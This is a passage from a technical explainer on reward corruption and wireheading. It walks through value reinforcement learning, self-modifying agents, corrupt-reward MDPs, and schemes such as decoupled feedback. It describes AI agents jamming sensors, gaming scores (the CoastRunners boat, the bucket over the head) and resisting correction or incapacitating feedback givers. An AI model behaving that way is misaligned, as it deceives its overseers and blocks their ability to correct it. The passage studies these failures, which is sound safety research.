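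There may also be no prior over the chosen functions that exactly matches the agent's predictions. The twenty-state experiment recovered its prior almost perfectly, but the programmers had generated $B$ from a prior over the same ten functions, so they knew that a match existed. When an agent learns $B$ from experience, nobody knows this in advance. Everitt and Hutter leave open what happens when there is no match.

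Their other construction starts from $C$ and builds $B$ to fit:

$$B(r \mid s) = \sum_u C(u)\, B\big(r \mid s, u(s)\big),$$

where the last factor is the probability of observing $r$ in state $s$ if the true reward is $u(s)$. This guarantees agreement, as long as the last factor is correct for working sensors. But to specify that factor, designers would have to know what the sensor does to each reward in each state, which Everitt and Hutter consider unrealistic, so they prefer to start from $B$. They also suggest that two simplicity-based priors like AIXI's, one over environments and one over utility functions, might turn out to agree closely enough. They do not claim to have a robust method.

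How close is close enough? They leave this open too, but for a single action the answer follows from the fact that the value function equals the expected observed reward. The paper doesn't include the calculation. Compared with an agent that acts on its prior, the most an agent can gain from action $a$ by falsifying its reward is

$$G(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_r r\,\big[B(r \mid s) - C(r \mid s)\big].$$

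If rewards lie between -1 and 1, and the differences between $B$ and $C$ add up to at most $\delta$ in every state, then $G(a)$ is at most $\delta$, so a small mismatch creates only a small incentive.

This matters because the exact test is probably too strict to use. It applies to every state the agent thinks possible, however unlikely. If the agent believes its sensor has a one-in-a-million chance of jamming by itself, whatever the agent does, then no action is permitted, and the theorem assumes that at least one is. A test with some tolerance would avoid this with little effect on the agent's incentives, but it would also let through more false readings.

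### Tampering that passes the test

The test compares probabilities, so a false signal can pass if it has the same probabilities as a true one. The test stops the chess agent from losing with a sensor that swaps 1 and -1, but only because the agent's priors for the two utility functions are unequal. If the priors were equal, the swap would pass, but Everitt and Hutter don't work through that case.

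With equal priors, the agent believes the true reward for a loss is -1 with probability 1/2 and 1 with probability 1/2. Swapping the two rewards leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the action passes. If the agent takes it, the true reward is -1 because the true function is $u_1$, but the sensor reports 1. The agent becomes certain that $u_2$ is right and that its supervisor wants it to lose. The probability of $u_1$ is then 0, and Bayes' rule can never raise it.

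The theorem still holds here because the agent has no reason to prefer tampering. A loss has an expected utility of 0, the same as the neutral position, whether the sensor is accurate or reversed. But the agent also has no reason to avoid tampering, so its choice depends on how it breaks ties, which the theorem does not specify.

In general, if the agent predicts its sensor's behaviour correctly, the only false readings that pass are those that swap rewards it considers equally likely. This gap matters because an agent evenly divided about its supervisor's values is the one that most needs accurate feedback. Armstrong's *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* had described a similar case involving people. Its list of actions that satisfy the principle includes a robot working out how people will answer and rewiring them to answer the opposite.

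Everitt and Hutter reply with an assumption they call "deliberate delusion": unless the agent deliberately tampers with its sensor, the sensor will work. Tampering takes effort that the agent could spend elsewhere, so an agent with nothing to gain from it will rarely do it. This is plausible for a complicated act like rewiring a sensor, but it makes working sensors only likely, not guaranteed. Their other argument, that altering a signal can never make the agent better informed, works against a jammed sensor, which destroys information. It is much weaker against a reversed sensor, which preserves the information but leaves the agent wrong and just as certain as it would have been with a working sensor.

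They also concede that the theorem does not rule out the agent breaking its sensor by accident, or somebody else breaking it. The consistency test can't prevent accidents the agent doesn't foresee, because it checks only the rewards that the agent predicts. An agent that believes its sensor works will pass the test and then learn from whatever the sensor reports. The assumption excludes the case that Everitt and colleagues imagined a year later, in which a house robot's sensor short-circuits in the shower.

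### Utility functions that favour a broken sensor

So far the candidate utility functions have scored only what happens on the board. But the state includes the sensor, so a utility function can score the sensor as well. Everitt and Hutter give the example

$$u^{\mathrm{RL}}(s) = d_s(u'(s)),$$

where $u'$ is some ordinary utility function and $d_s$ is the delusion function. This scores a state by the number that comes out of the sensor. With the sensor stuck at 1, every position on the board is worth 1, and an agent that believed in this function would jam its sensor for the same reason that a reward maximiser does. Hibbard's remedy of giving the agent a utility function therefore works only if the function is of the right kind.

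Let $u'$ be the true utility function $u^*$. Then $u^{\mathrm{RL}}$ assigns to every state exactly the reward that the agent will observe there, whether or not the sensor works. A value learner discards only functions that contradict an observed reward, so it will never discard $u^{\mathrm{RL}}$. While the sensor works, $u^{\mathrm{RL}}$ and $u^*$ agree, and their relative probabilities stay as the prior set them. A false reading contradicts $u^*$, so the agent discards the true function and keeps $u^{\mathrm{RL}}$.

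The consistency test gives some protection, as a calculation that is not in the paper shows. Suppose $u^{\mathrm{RL}}$ and $u^*$ are the only two candidates, and the agent gives $u^{\mathrm{RL}}$ probability $w$. The agent considers losing a chess game with its sensor stuck at 1. It predicts a reward of 1 with certainty, but believes that reward is merited only with probability $w$, because $u^*$ assigns -1 to a loss. The test forbids the action unless $w = 1$, so even a slight belief in $u^*$, the true function, is enough to block it. But if the agent loses a game without tampering with the sensor, and the sensor happens to report 1, $w$ becomes 1. If the agent then acted again with its new beliefs, jamming the sensor would pass the test, and the agent would want to do it.

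The solution Everitt and Hutter propose is to admit only utility functions that depend on the inner state and ignore the sensor. Changing the sensor then changes no candidate's score, and it changes no weighted average of the candidates' scores either. An agent that maximises such an average can care only about its effect on the inner state. (Hibbard told them that his own functions were different in spirit, though they think a similar argument covers both.)

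But designers can impose this restriction only if they know which part of the agent's representation is the sensor, and they may not. The consistency test was attractive because it did not require this knowledge. Everitt and Hutter therefore look for functions that depend only slightly on the sensor. If altering the sensor changes a function's score by at most $\varepsilon$, the agent can gain at most $\varepsilon$ from altering it.

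Everitt and Hutter's candidate utility functions treat the state as a long string of binary digits, apply one small scoring function to every stretch of $k$ digits, and add up the results. If the sensor takes up only a few digits, it affects few terms of the sum. This approach requires the agent's representation to be laid out roughly like the world, and the supervisor to care equally about every part of the world. The second assumption suits a goal like having many happy people in many places better than one like winning at chess. Everitt and Hutter say that these assumptions need more study. They also think the precaution may be unnecessary, because functions like $u^{\mathrm{RL}}$ may have such low prior probability that they never matter.

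### Acting more than once

The theorem covers one action followed by one reward. An agent that acts repeatedly has a reason not to learn if it judges its later actions by its current beliefs about values.

The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* gives a simple example. A drone is delivering a sandwich to someone who is equally likely to be at home or at work, and it can find out which for a small penalty. A delivery to the right place is worth 1, and a delivery to the wrong place is worth 0. The drone scores every plan by what it believes now, so going to either place is worth 1/2, even if it would first find out where the person is. Finding out would only add the penalty, so the drone doesn't do it.

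If we change the example so that the trip home saves fuel worth 0.1, the drone avoids even free information. Without news, it flies home, which it currently values at 0.6. If it will hear where the customer is, there is an even chance that it will fly to work instead, which it currently values at only 0.5. The news therefore lowers its expected value to 0.55, and the drone would give up as much as 0.05 to avoid hearing it. If it judged each trip by the beliefs it would have at the time, the news would raise its expected value from 0.6 to 1.05.

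Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, compare an agent that uses its current beliefs to a man who keeps making dentist appointments and cancelling them at the last moment. An agent that understands how new data will change its aims could do something worse than dither. It could stop the data by incapacitating the people who provide the feedback.

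The 2016 paper avoids this by having the agent judge an outcome by the beliefs it will hold afterwards. But in a companion paper published the same year, Everitt and Hutter had recommended nearly the opposite for agents that can rewrite themselves. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, give each action two parts, one that affects the world and one that selects the policy or utility function the agent will use at the next step. Future utility counts for less by a factor $\gamma$ per step, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. They compare three kinds of agent:

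| Agent | Judges the future by | Assumes its future actions come from | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the utility function it will have then | either policy | adopts a function that scores everything 1 |
| Ignorant | its current utility function | its current policy | may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | its current utility function | the policy it will really have | makes only harmless changes |

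Their chess program illustrates the hedonistic case. A bug in its text interface lets it type a command that sets its utility function to 1 in every situation. It then has maximum utility and no reason to win, and its only remaining goal may be to stop anyone from changing the function back. A realistic agent would leave the function alone because it would foresee that its later self would play badly after the change.

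The proof for the realistic agent follows the same reasoning. Suppose the agent considers switching to a policy that would act worse, by its current utility function, after some observation. Because it gives every observation a positive probability, the switch would lower its expected utility, so keeping the old policy is better. Everitt and colleagues conclude that self-modification is harmless "if and only if" the agent anticipates its consequences and judges them by its current utility function. This means harmless only by the standard of that function, and the agent will also resist its designers if they try to correct a badly specified function. The result does not rule out the agent tampering with its observations, for example by hacking the chessboard program to report wins.

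The result also needs an agent that always picks the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, allowed it to fall short of the best by a small amount $\varepsilon$ and found that the loss after $t$ steps could be as large as

$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

The second term is everything the agent could have achieved from then on. The loss can grow because the agent discounts the future, so a self-modification that does great harm much later looks like a small mistake now. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the worst case is a total loss by step 67. An agent that optimises perfectly but whose utility function is off by 0.01 loses at most 0.2 out of a possible 10, however much time passes. Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases for an agent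 that can change anything about itself and that nobody can correct, and don't claim that such agents would typically do this badly.

Value reinforcement learning resembles the hedonistic design in judging the future by what the agent will believe then, but the value learner has a fixed rule for turning rewards into beliefs, while the hedonistic agent can install any utility function it likes. *Value learners & wireheading* points out about Dewey's version that a fixed rule for changing utility functions in response to experience amounts to a single utility function over whole histories. A realistic agent would want to preserve that function, so it would keep learning. If learning instead meant having its utility function overwritten from outside, the same agent would prefer to turn itself into one that can't learn.

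Neither 2016 paper addresses whether an agent that could edit itself would keep the consistency test. The test limits the agent's actions but isn't part of its value function. Tampering would often score higher under that function, so the agent would have a reason to delete the test, unless the test also applied to the consequences of deleting it. Everitt and Hutter list combining the two results as an open problem.

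In 2018 they restated the test to cover whole policies. The agent now has a separate component that learns what the supervisor values. A policy is allowed only if the agent expects the component's belief in each candidate reward function to stay the same on average. Under some assumptions, an agent limited to such policies has no incentive to feed the component false data in order to change its beliefs.

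Everitt and Hutter worry that sometimes no policy will pass the test. Suppose the agent has worked out that its supervisor hates losing, while its learning component is still uncertain about this. The agent can then predict which way honest feedback will move the component's beliefs, and the test counts this as manipulation. They suggest comparing the expected beliefs with those that some default policy would lead to, rather than with the current beliefs. An agent with a single integrated set of beliefs doesn't need the test, because it can never expect its beliefs to move in a particular direction. However, such agents are hard to build and often impossible to compute.

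Even an integrated agent can come to prefer a state with a false reward without aiming to deceive itself. If reward is its only evidence, a truly good state and a state with a faulty sensor can produce identical observations.

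## Can an agent learn the true reward when any observed reward may be false?

In general it can't, because whatever rewards an agent has observed, they fit equally well with the states it prefers being good or bad. Everitt and colleagues prove this in their 2017 paper. They also prove that even when nearly all rewards are accurate, an agent designed to maximise only the true reward can end up with almost none of it.

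### A decision process with false rewards

A corrupt-reward Markov decision process, or CRMDP, starts as an ordinary Markov decision process with a finite number of states and actions, in which each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1. To this Everitt and colleagues add a *corruption function* $C_s$ for each state, which turns the true reward into the observed reward:

$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s)).$$

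The dot marks the true reward and the hat marks the reward the agent observes. A state is corrupt if the two differ. The corruption function has the same form as the delusion function of the 2016 model, but the agent now acts many times and can observe a false reward without having tampered with its sensor. The cleaning robot's corruption function returns the true reward unchanged in most of the house, but in the shower, where water short-circuits the sensor, it returns 1 for every true reward.

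OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that a high score would go with a good race. By circling a lagoon, the agent scored on average 20% more than human players, even though it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way. In a CRMDP, the observed reward is the game's score, and the true reward is whatever the designers wanted, perhaps the boat's final position or its finishing time. On the agent's loop, the corruption function turns a true reward at or near 0 into a high observed one. The agent had no broken sensor, but this still counts as corruption because the function represents only the difference between the two rewards, whatever the reason for it.

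An agent that hijacks its reward channel fits the same description, provided the state includes the channel's condition. Hijacking is then an action that leads to states where the observed reward is high regardless of the true reward.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a miniature boat race in which the observed and true rewards can be compared exactly. The boat earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile clockwise. A second score, hidden from the agent, is the distance the boat has moved clockwise minus the distance it has moved back. The boat can earn as many points by repeatedly stepping off an arrow tile and on again as by sailing laps, but its hidden score then stays near 0. The reward for stepping back is the most misleading, because the boat loses ground without an extra penalty. A CRMDP attaches rewards to states, not moves, so it can represent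 this race only if the state includes the boat's last move. This is not a real restriction, because adding states is always possible.

Everitt and colleagues assume that the corruption function never changes, so corruption, unlike ordinary noise, doesn't average out. The robot's average reading in the shower is still 1 after a million visits, and in general the agent learns nothing more about a state's reward by returning to it.

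### Measuring failure

The agent knows only that its CRMDP belongs to a class of candidates, each with its own transitions, true rewards and corruption function. Its policy can depend on the states it has visited, the actions it has taken and the rewards it has observed, but not on the true rewards.

Let $G_t(\mu, \pi)$ be the total true reward that policy $\pi$ can expect over $t$ steps in world $\mu$. The *regret* of the policy in that world is

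$$\mathrm{Reg}_t(\mu, \pi) = \max_{\pi'} G_t(\mu, \pi') - G_t(\mu, \pi),$$

which is how much less it earns than the best policy for somebody who knows the world already. Since each reward is between 0 and 1, the average regret per step is also between 0 and 1. The *worst-case regret* of a policy is its regret in whichever candidate world suits it least. This is a harsh standard. A policy that does well in a thousand candidate worlds and terribly in one has a terrible worst-case regret, even if the one bad world is very improbable.

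### Every world has a mirror image

Suppose the house robot can stand in the shower, where it observes a reward of 1, or bake cakes, where it observes 0.8. Here are two worlds in which it would observe exactly that:

| | Observed reward | True reward if the shower's reward is false | True reward if the cakes' reward is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cakes | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The robot gets the same observations in both worlds, so it must behave the same way in both. Suppose it spends a fraction $p$ of its time in the shower. If the shower's reward is false, the robot should have baked cakes all along, and it loses $0.8p$ per step. If the cakes' reward is false, it should have stayed in the shower, and it loses $0.8(1-p)$ per step. The two losses add up to 0.8 for every $p$, so one of them must be at least 0.4. Splitting its time evenly minimizes the robot's worst-case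 loss, but it still loses 0.4 per step in either world.

Everitt and colleagues' "No Free Lunch" theorem generalises this. Suppose the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and that the class of candidates contains every true reward function combined with every corruption function. Take any world $\mu$ and construct its mirror image $\mu^-$ by flipping the true rewards and adjusting the corruption to match:

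$$\dot R^-(s) = 1 - \dot R(s), \qquad C^-_s(x) = C_s(1-x).$$

The mirror world's corruption function first maps the reward $r$ back to $1-r$ and then applies the original $C_s$, so the observed reward is still $C_s(\dot R(s))$. Because the rewards are evenly spaced, $1-r$ is a possible reward whenever $r$ is, so the mirror world is also in the class.

No policy can tell $\mu$ from $\mu^-$, so it visits the same states with the same probabilities in both. The true rewards of each visit add up to 1 across the two worlds, and over $t$ steps

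$$G_t(\mu, \pi) + G_t(\mu^-, \pi) = t.$$

Now let $M$ be the most true reward that any policy can expect in $\mu$, and $m$ the least. The worst policy in $\mu$ is the best one in $\mu^-$, where it earns $t - m$. Add the regrets of our policy in the two worlds:

$$\big[M - G_t(\mu, \pi)\big] + \big[(t - m) - (t - G_t(\mu, \pi))\big] = M - m.$$

The policy has dropped out. Whatever it does, its two regrets add up to $M - m$, so the larger one is at least half of that. But $M - m$ is also the regret of the worst possible policy in $\mu$. If we choose the world where this gap is widest, we get the theorem:

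$$\max_{\mu} \mathrm{Reg}_t(\mu, \pi) \;\ge\; \tfrac12 \max_{\check\pi} \max_{\mu} \mathrm{Reg}_t(\mu, \check\pi).$$

Every policy has a worst-case regret at least half as large as the largest that any policy could have.

Everitt and colleagues later summarise this as showing that no agent can outperform a random one. That is looser than what they proved, and it is false if "a random agent" means one that picks actions at random. Suppose an environment has two states and ten actions, one of which leads to state 1 and the other nine to state 2. An agent that picks actions at random spends 90% of its time in state 2. If state 1 is worth 1 and state 2 is worth 0, it loses 0.9 per step. An agent that alternates between the states never loses more than about 0.5 per step. This meets the theorem's bound, since the largest possible loss is 1, and it beats the random agent in the worst case. If the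 observed rewards are accurate, a simple reward maximiser will beat both.

Leike and colleagues pose much the same puzzle with a garden. The agent earns reward for each tomato plant that looks watered. It can water the plants, which keep drying out, or put a bucket over its head, which makes them all look watered. The agent may be unable to tell the bucket from a legitimate solution, such as turning on a sprinkler, because both could give it the same observations and rewards. Leike and colleagues trained two deep reinforcement learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, on a set of such problems. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward but did badly on the hidden score. The researchers expected this because neither agent had a mechanism for handling a misspecified reward.

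Everitt and colleagues consider their theorem unsurprising. If every corruption function is possible, the observed reward has no connection to the true reward, so an agent should not be expected to learn one from the other. They take the result as a reason to state exactly how the two rewards are connected.

### Limiting what can go wrong

It would be natural to assume that the observed reward is never off by more than some small amount. All of the paper's examples violate this assumption, though. The shower may be worth nothing and still yield the maximum. So Everitt and colleagues limit how many states can be corrupt, not how badly. They assume that

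- the designers have made certain states safe, such as those where the agent is back in the lab, so that rewards there are always accurate, and
- at most $q$ of the remaining *risky* states are corrupt.

Limiting corruption to at most $q$ states is enough to block the mirror argument. The mirror image of a world with accurate rewards has a false reward in every state except those worth exactly 1/2, so it usually has more than $q$ corrupt states and is ruled out.

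The assumption that the number of corrupt states is limited suits the shower example better than the hijacked channel. If a chess program's sensor can either work or be stuck at 1, every board position corresponds to two states, one for each condition of the sensor. Nearly all the states with the stuck sensor are corrupt, so a single fault gives almost half of the program's states false rewards. A bound on the number of corrupt states is then of little use unless the agent rarely has access to its sensor.

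Everitt and colleagues also assume that the environment is easy. The agent can get from any state to any other in a finite expected time, so it can't get trapped, and it can stay in any state for as long as it likes. Good states are also common among the risky ones. For every number $\delta$ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction $\delta$ of the risky states have a true reward below $\delta$, so at least half of them have a true reward of 1/2 or more. Without this condition, the only good state might be a corrupt one with an observed reward of 0, and no agent could reasonably be expected to find it. The safe states need not be good, because if one were, the agent could avoid the problem of corrupt rewards by staying there.

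The assumption that an agent can stay where it is and keep collecting reward rarely holds outside toy problems. But it makes the paper's negative result stronger, because the agent fails even under such favourable conditions.

### An agent that wants only the true reward

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" compares two Bayesian agents. Each has a prior that gives every candidate world some probability, and updates it on what it observes. The RL agent picks the policy with the highest expected *observed* reward, while the CR (for "corrupt reward") agent picks the one with the highest expected *true* reward. Given enough time, both typically explore first, then use what they have learned differently. The CR agent will avoid a state with a high observed reward if it concludes that the state is probably corrupt and worthless.

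One would expect the CR agent to do well. It treats reward purely as evidence, as a value learner should, and unlike the 2016 value learner it doesn't have to take every reading at face value. But consider four risky states, A, B, C and D, with possible rewards of 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. The agent can move to any state it likes and stay there, and it knows that at most two states are corrupt. It visits all four and observes the rewards in the second column below. Going back to a state will only produce the same number, so there is nothing more to learn, and the agent settles wherever it now expects the highest true reward. The remaining columns give, for each state it might choose, a possible world in which that choice is a disaster:

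| State | Observed reward | True reward if it settles in A | True reward if it settles in B | True reward if it settles in C | True reward if it settles in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/4 | **1/4** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/2 | **1/4** | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| C | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | **1/4** | 3/4 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1/4** |

An agent that thinks corruption is unlikely will settle in D. But in the world shown in the last column, D is actually the worst state and A the best, and the sensors in both are wrong. The agent earns 1/4 per step forever when it could have earned 1, so its average regret is 3/4. A more suspicious agent might distrust the maximum reward and settle in C, but that choice fails in another world. Even an agent that chooses A fails in the world where every sensor works.

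All four worlds satisfy the assumptions, since each has at most two corrupt states and enough good states. If the agent knew that at most one state was corrupt, these observations would let it be sure of D's reward. If only D's reward were false, no state would have a true reward of 1, which the easy-environment assumption rules out. For D's true reward to be lower than observed, another state would need a true reward of 1 and a lower observed reward, so two states would be corrupt.

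The theorem is the same construction with $n$ risky states. For any $n$ of at least 2, Everitt and colleagues describe a class of CRMDPs that satisfies both assumptions and in which the RL agent and the CR agent each have a long-run average worst-case regret of

$$1 - \frac{1}{n}.$$

With 100 risky states, this is 0.99. The agent earns 0.01 per step when it could earn 1, even though 98 of the 100 rewards are accurate and it knows that at least 98 are. Safe states don't help, because in this model the agent learns in a safe state only what that state is worth, which in this construction is always the minimum. Everitt and colleagues state the bound in their conference paper with $n$ as the number of all states, including safe ones, but the proof in the longer report establishes it only with $n$ as the number of risky states.

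For the CR agent, the theorem includes a condition on the prior. In at least one world of the class, once the agent has seen every state's reward, it must expect strictly more true reward from one state than from any other. Otherwise it might be indifferent between several states, and the construction depends on which one it settles in. Nearly every prior meets this condition. The exceptions are some highly uniform priors, which form a set of measure zero, like a line on a sheet of paper. The RL agent needs no such condition if exactly one state has an observed reward of 1, because it will always go there.

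### How bad is this for reward as evidence?

Going to D is the right choice given what the CR agent knows. Suppose it considers only two worlds, one where every sensor works, with probability 0.97, and the one in the last column, with probability 0.03. It then expects a true reward of about 0.98 from D and 0.27 from A, and its expected regret from going to D is only $0.03 \times 0.75$, or a little over 0.02 per step. The theorem shows that a sensible choice can lead to high regret, and that the agent will never find out when it does. It doesn't show that this will usually happen. The theorem is also about one class of worlds, constructed for the proof, and regret may be much lower in other classes that satisfy the same assumptions.

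The worst case is still a concern because an agent that searches many states for a high reward is also searching for inflated ones. If corruption struck states at random, two false rewards among 100 would seldom affect the agent's preferred state, but the search makes this more likely. The boat, for example, went to the lagoon because the score there was too high.

The result also bears on Everitt and Hutter's 2016 idea of an agent that discounts the readings of a broken sensor. The CR agent is the version of that idea that is still possible when nobody can specify how each state distorts the reward. It has no incentive to deceive itself, but it can still stay in a corrupt state forever because all its evidence about that state comes from the corrupt sensor. Everitt and colleagues conclude that using reward as evidence instead of as a target is "no magic bullet". Removing the incentive to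 tamper does not solve this problem, since an agent can mistake a false reward for the true one without tampering with anything.

They add that their results don't apply when the exact relation between observed and true reward is known, because the designers could then define an uncorrupted reward. If a sensor reverses the reward, for example, they can reverse it back. This works less well for the shower, where designers who know the sensor is stuck at 1 have a reason to ignore it but can't learn from that how good it is to stand in the shower.

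### Smooth rewards and spiky errors

The paper itself proposes either giving the agent feedback about states other than the one it is in or having it choose at random among states with high observed rewards. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski et al., 2019) presents an approach that needs neither. It keeps the CRMDP but replaces the limit on the number of corrupt states with an assumption about how rewards vary from one state to the next.

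The designers supply a distance between every pair of states, and the true rewards of two states never differ by more than that distance. Two states clash if their *observed* rewards differ by more than it. Corruption is "spiky" if every corrupt state clashes with the accurate states more than any accurate state clashes with all the others, whether one counts the clashes or adds up their sizes. If corruption is spiky, the agent can find the false rewards by ranking the states from most to least clashing and marking each in turn as corrupt, until it reaches one that doesn't clash with any unmarked state. Mancuso and colleagues prove that this marks all the corrupt states and no others.

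The agent then replaces each false reward with the lowest value that the accurate states permit. For example, a marked state at a distance of 3 from an accurate state worth 10 must be worth at least 7. If some optimal policy avoids the corrupt states, an agent that maximises these repaired rewards will behave optimally.

They tested this on a grid of five by five cells. The true reward is 10 in the goal corner and falls to 6 at the far edges, but two other corners falsely report 11. PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, went straight to one of the false corners and earned a true reward of 48 per episode. With the detection procedure added, it earned 64, the same as when Mancuso and colleagues trained it on the true rewards, although it needed about 1.8 times as many episodes to learn. In a second grid, they put false rewards on the way to the goal, so that no optimal policy could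 avoid them. The agent still earned 64, in about twice the episodes. (They warn that the episode counts are noisy.)

The assumption works by excluding worlds like those in the table of four states. If A, B, C and D lie on a line, 1/4 apart, the observed rewards rise from 1/4 to 1 without any two differing by more than the distance between their states, so the agent trusts all of them. In the last column, the true reward drops from 1 in A to 1/2 in B, twice as much as the distance allows. The assumption rules out that world, so the agent is right to settle in D.

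But whoever sets the distances must already know a good deal about the true reward, at least how quickly it can change. If a fault inflates the reward gradually over a large region, no single state stands out and the procedure can miss it. In chess, the true reward itself can change sharply, because one move can turn a drawn position into a lost one. If the designers set the distance between such positions large enough to permit that jump, the procedure will also accept a false jump of the same size between them.

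## When can an agent check feedback from one place against another?

An agent can check its feedback if it can learn the value of a state while it is in a different one. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not allow this. The house robot can learn the value of showering only in the shower, where its sensor is broken. Everitt and colleagues call a state "self-observing" if the agent can learn its value only by being there. If the observed reward of such a state is far too high, the agent will be drawn to it and cannot discover the error from anywhere else. Their 2017 paper therefore considers what changes when the robot can ask someone in the kitchen about the value of showering.

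### Feedback about other states

In a CRMDP with *decoupled feedback*, an agent in state $s$ sees a pair

$$\langle s', \hat R_s(s') \rangle.$$

Here $s'$ is a randomly drawn state, possibly $s$ itself, and $\hat R_s(s')$ is the reward of $s'$ as the agent observes it from $s$. The second entry is blank if the agent can learn nothing about $s'$ from $s$. An *observation graph* has an arrow from $s$ to $s'$ whenever the agent can observe the reward of $s'$ from $s$. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the only arrows go from each state to itself.

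A state now counts as corrupt if an agent in that state observes a false reward for at least one state, whether its own or another. As in the previous section, the designers may have made some states safe, and at most $q$ of the others are corrupt. This definition suits a fault such as a wet sensor, which garbles every message the robot receives in the shower, whichever state the message is about. The same message would arrive intact in the kitchen. As with ordinary reward, the limit of $q$ helps little if the robot has permanently jammed its sensor.

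Some limit on corruption is still necessary. If every state might be corrupt, the agent can't distinguish a world where all its observations are true from one where they are all false in a consistent way.

Everitt and colleagues give an example with two states, which could be the shower and the kitchen. Each is worth either 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one of them is corrupt. From both places, it observes that the shower is worth 0 and the kitchen 1. An ordinary learner would see only half of this, the 0 while in the shower and the 1 while in the kitchen. For each possible pair of true rewards, the table shows which states would have to be corrupt to produce those observations:

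| True reward of shower, kitchen | Corrupt states, with decoupled feedback | Corrupt states, with ordinary reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | Both | Kitchen |
| 0, 1 | Neither | Neither |
| 1, 0 | Both | Both |
| 1, 1 | Both | Shower |

Since at most one state is corrupt, the agent with decoupled feedback can rule out every row except the second. The ordinary learner can rule out only the third, so it still can't tell whether the shower is as good as the kitchen, or whether the kitchen is as bad as the shower.

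The agent was lucky here, because its two sets of observations matched. If it had observed from the shower that showering was worth 1, and from the kitchen that it was worth 0, it would have known that one of the two states was corrupt, but not which one.

### How many observers are enough

Let $O(s')$ be the set of states from which the agent can observe the reward of $s'$. Everitt and colleagues prove (as Theorem 19 of their longer report) that an agent can learn every state's true reward in a finite expected number of steps, provided that it can get from any state to any other and that, for each $s'$, either

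- $O(s')$ contains a safe state, or
- $O(s')$ contains more than $2q$ states.

If there is a safe state, the agent goes there and trusts what it observes. Otherwise, it has to compare observations from different states. Suppose at most $q$ states are corrupt, and the agent observes the same reward for $s'$ from $q+1$ different states. At least one of those observations is accurate, so the reward must be the true one. This holds even if all the corrupt states distort the reward in the same way.

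With $2q+1$ observing states, the agent is certain to find at least $q+1$ that agree on the true reward, because at most $q$ are corrupt. A false reward can come from at most $q$ states, so it is never the majority. If $q = 2$, for example, five observers include at least three accurate ones. With only four, two could be accurate and two corrupt, and the agent might face a tie. Going back to the same state doesn't break the tie, since the corruption there never changes.

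It remains to show that the agent can collect all these observations in finite time, and wandering at random is enough. Let $D$ be the expected number of steps, by the best route, between the two states that are furthest apart. The best route to any given state takes at most $2D$ steps with probability at least 1/2. An agent that picks among $|A|$ actions at random will happen to follow this route for $2D$ steps with probability $1/|A|^{2D}$, so on average it reaches the state within $4D|A|^{2D}$ steps. On each visit it hears about a particular $s'$ with probability $1/|S|$, where $|S|$ is the number of states, so it needs $|S|$ visits on average. There are $|S|^2$ pairs of states, and the expected total is therefore at most

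$$4D\,|A|^{2D}\,|S|^3.$$

For a house with ten states, three actions and $D = 2$, this comes to 648,000 steps. The theorem only requires the number to be finite, and a robot that explored less aimlessly would be much faster. If it could stay in each place until it had heard about all ten states, it would need about 29 observations per place on average, or roughly 300 in total, plus the time to move between places.

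Everitt and colleagues add that an agent could need slightly fewer observers if it worked out which states are corrupt and ignored them. Suppose $q = 1$ and the robot can observe the kitchen's reward from three places. The observations from two of them match, but the one from the shower differs. The shower must be the one corrupt state, so every other state is accurate and the robot can trust a single observation made in any of them.

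### What this does for regret

In the previous section's worst case, the CR agent, which maximises expected true reward, missed nearly all the reward it could have had. With decoupled feedback that meets the condition above, its average regret per step falls to 0 over time (Theorem 20).

To prove this, Everitt and colleagues first construct a simpler policy. It explores until it knows the true rewards and then runs UCRL2, an existing algorithm that learns to act well when rewards are accurate. Over $t$ steps, the regret of this policy is at most

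$$N + c\,D\,|S|\sqrt{t\,|A|\log t} + \sqrt{t},$$

where $N$ is the bound on exploration time and $c$ is a constant. The last term covers the small chance that UCRL2 fails. The whole expression grows more slowly than $t$, so the regret per step goes to 0.

The CR agent need not follow this policy, but it can't do much worse in any world it considers possible, because it picks the policy with the lowest expected regret under its prior. If it kept losing an amount $k$ per step in some world with prior probability $b$, its expected regret would be at least about $bk$ per step. The simpler policy would eventually have lower expected regret, so the CR agent would not have chosen its own policy.

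The CR agent therefore failed before because it lacked data, not because its aim was wrong. It also no longer needs good states to be common, or the ability to stay in any state it chooses. But the result covers only the long run. While learning, the agent may have to visit every state, including the bad ones, and the theorem assumes that none of them is a trap.

### Four ways of giving feedback

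Everitt and colleagues use the theorem to compare ordinary reward with three other schemes that researchers had proposed.

In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others introduced in 2016, a human and an agent act in the same world and have the same reward function, which only the human knows. The agent infers it from the human's actions. If the human picks one action over another, the states that follow the chosen action must be worth at least as much as those that would have followed the other. Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison proposed in 2016 that agents learn values from stories, such as news reports, novels and fairy tales, which describe what people do and how it turns out. In the last scheme, a version of *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*, a person occasionally evaluates a situation carefully.

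| Scheme | Where the agent can learn the reward of a state | Does it meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | Only in that state | Only if there is no corruption |
| CIRL | In states a few steps away | Often not |
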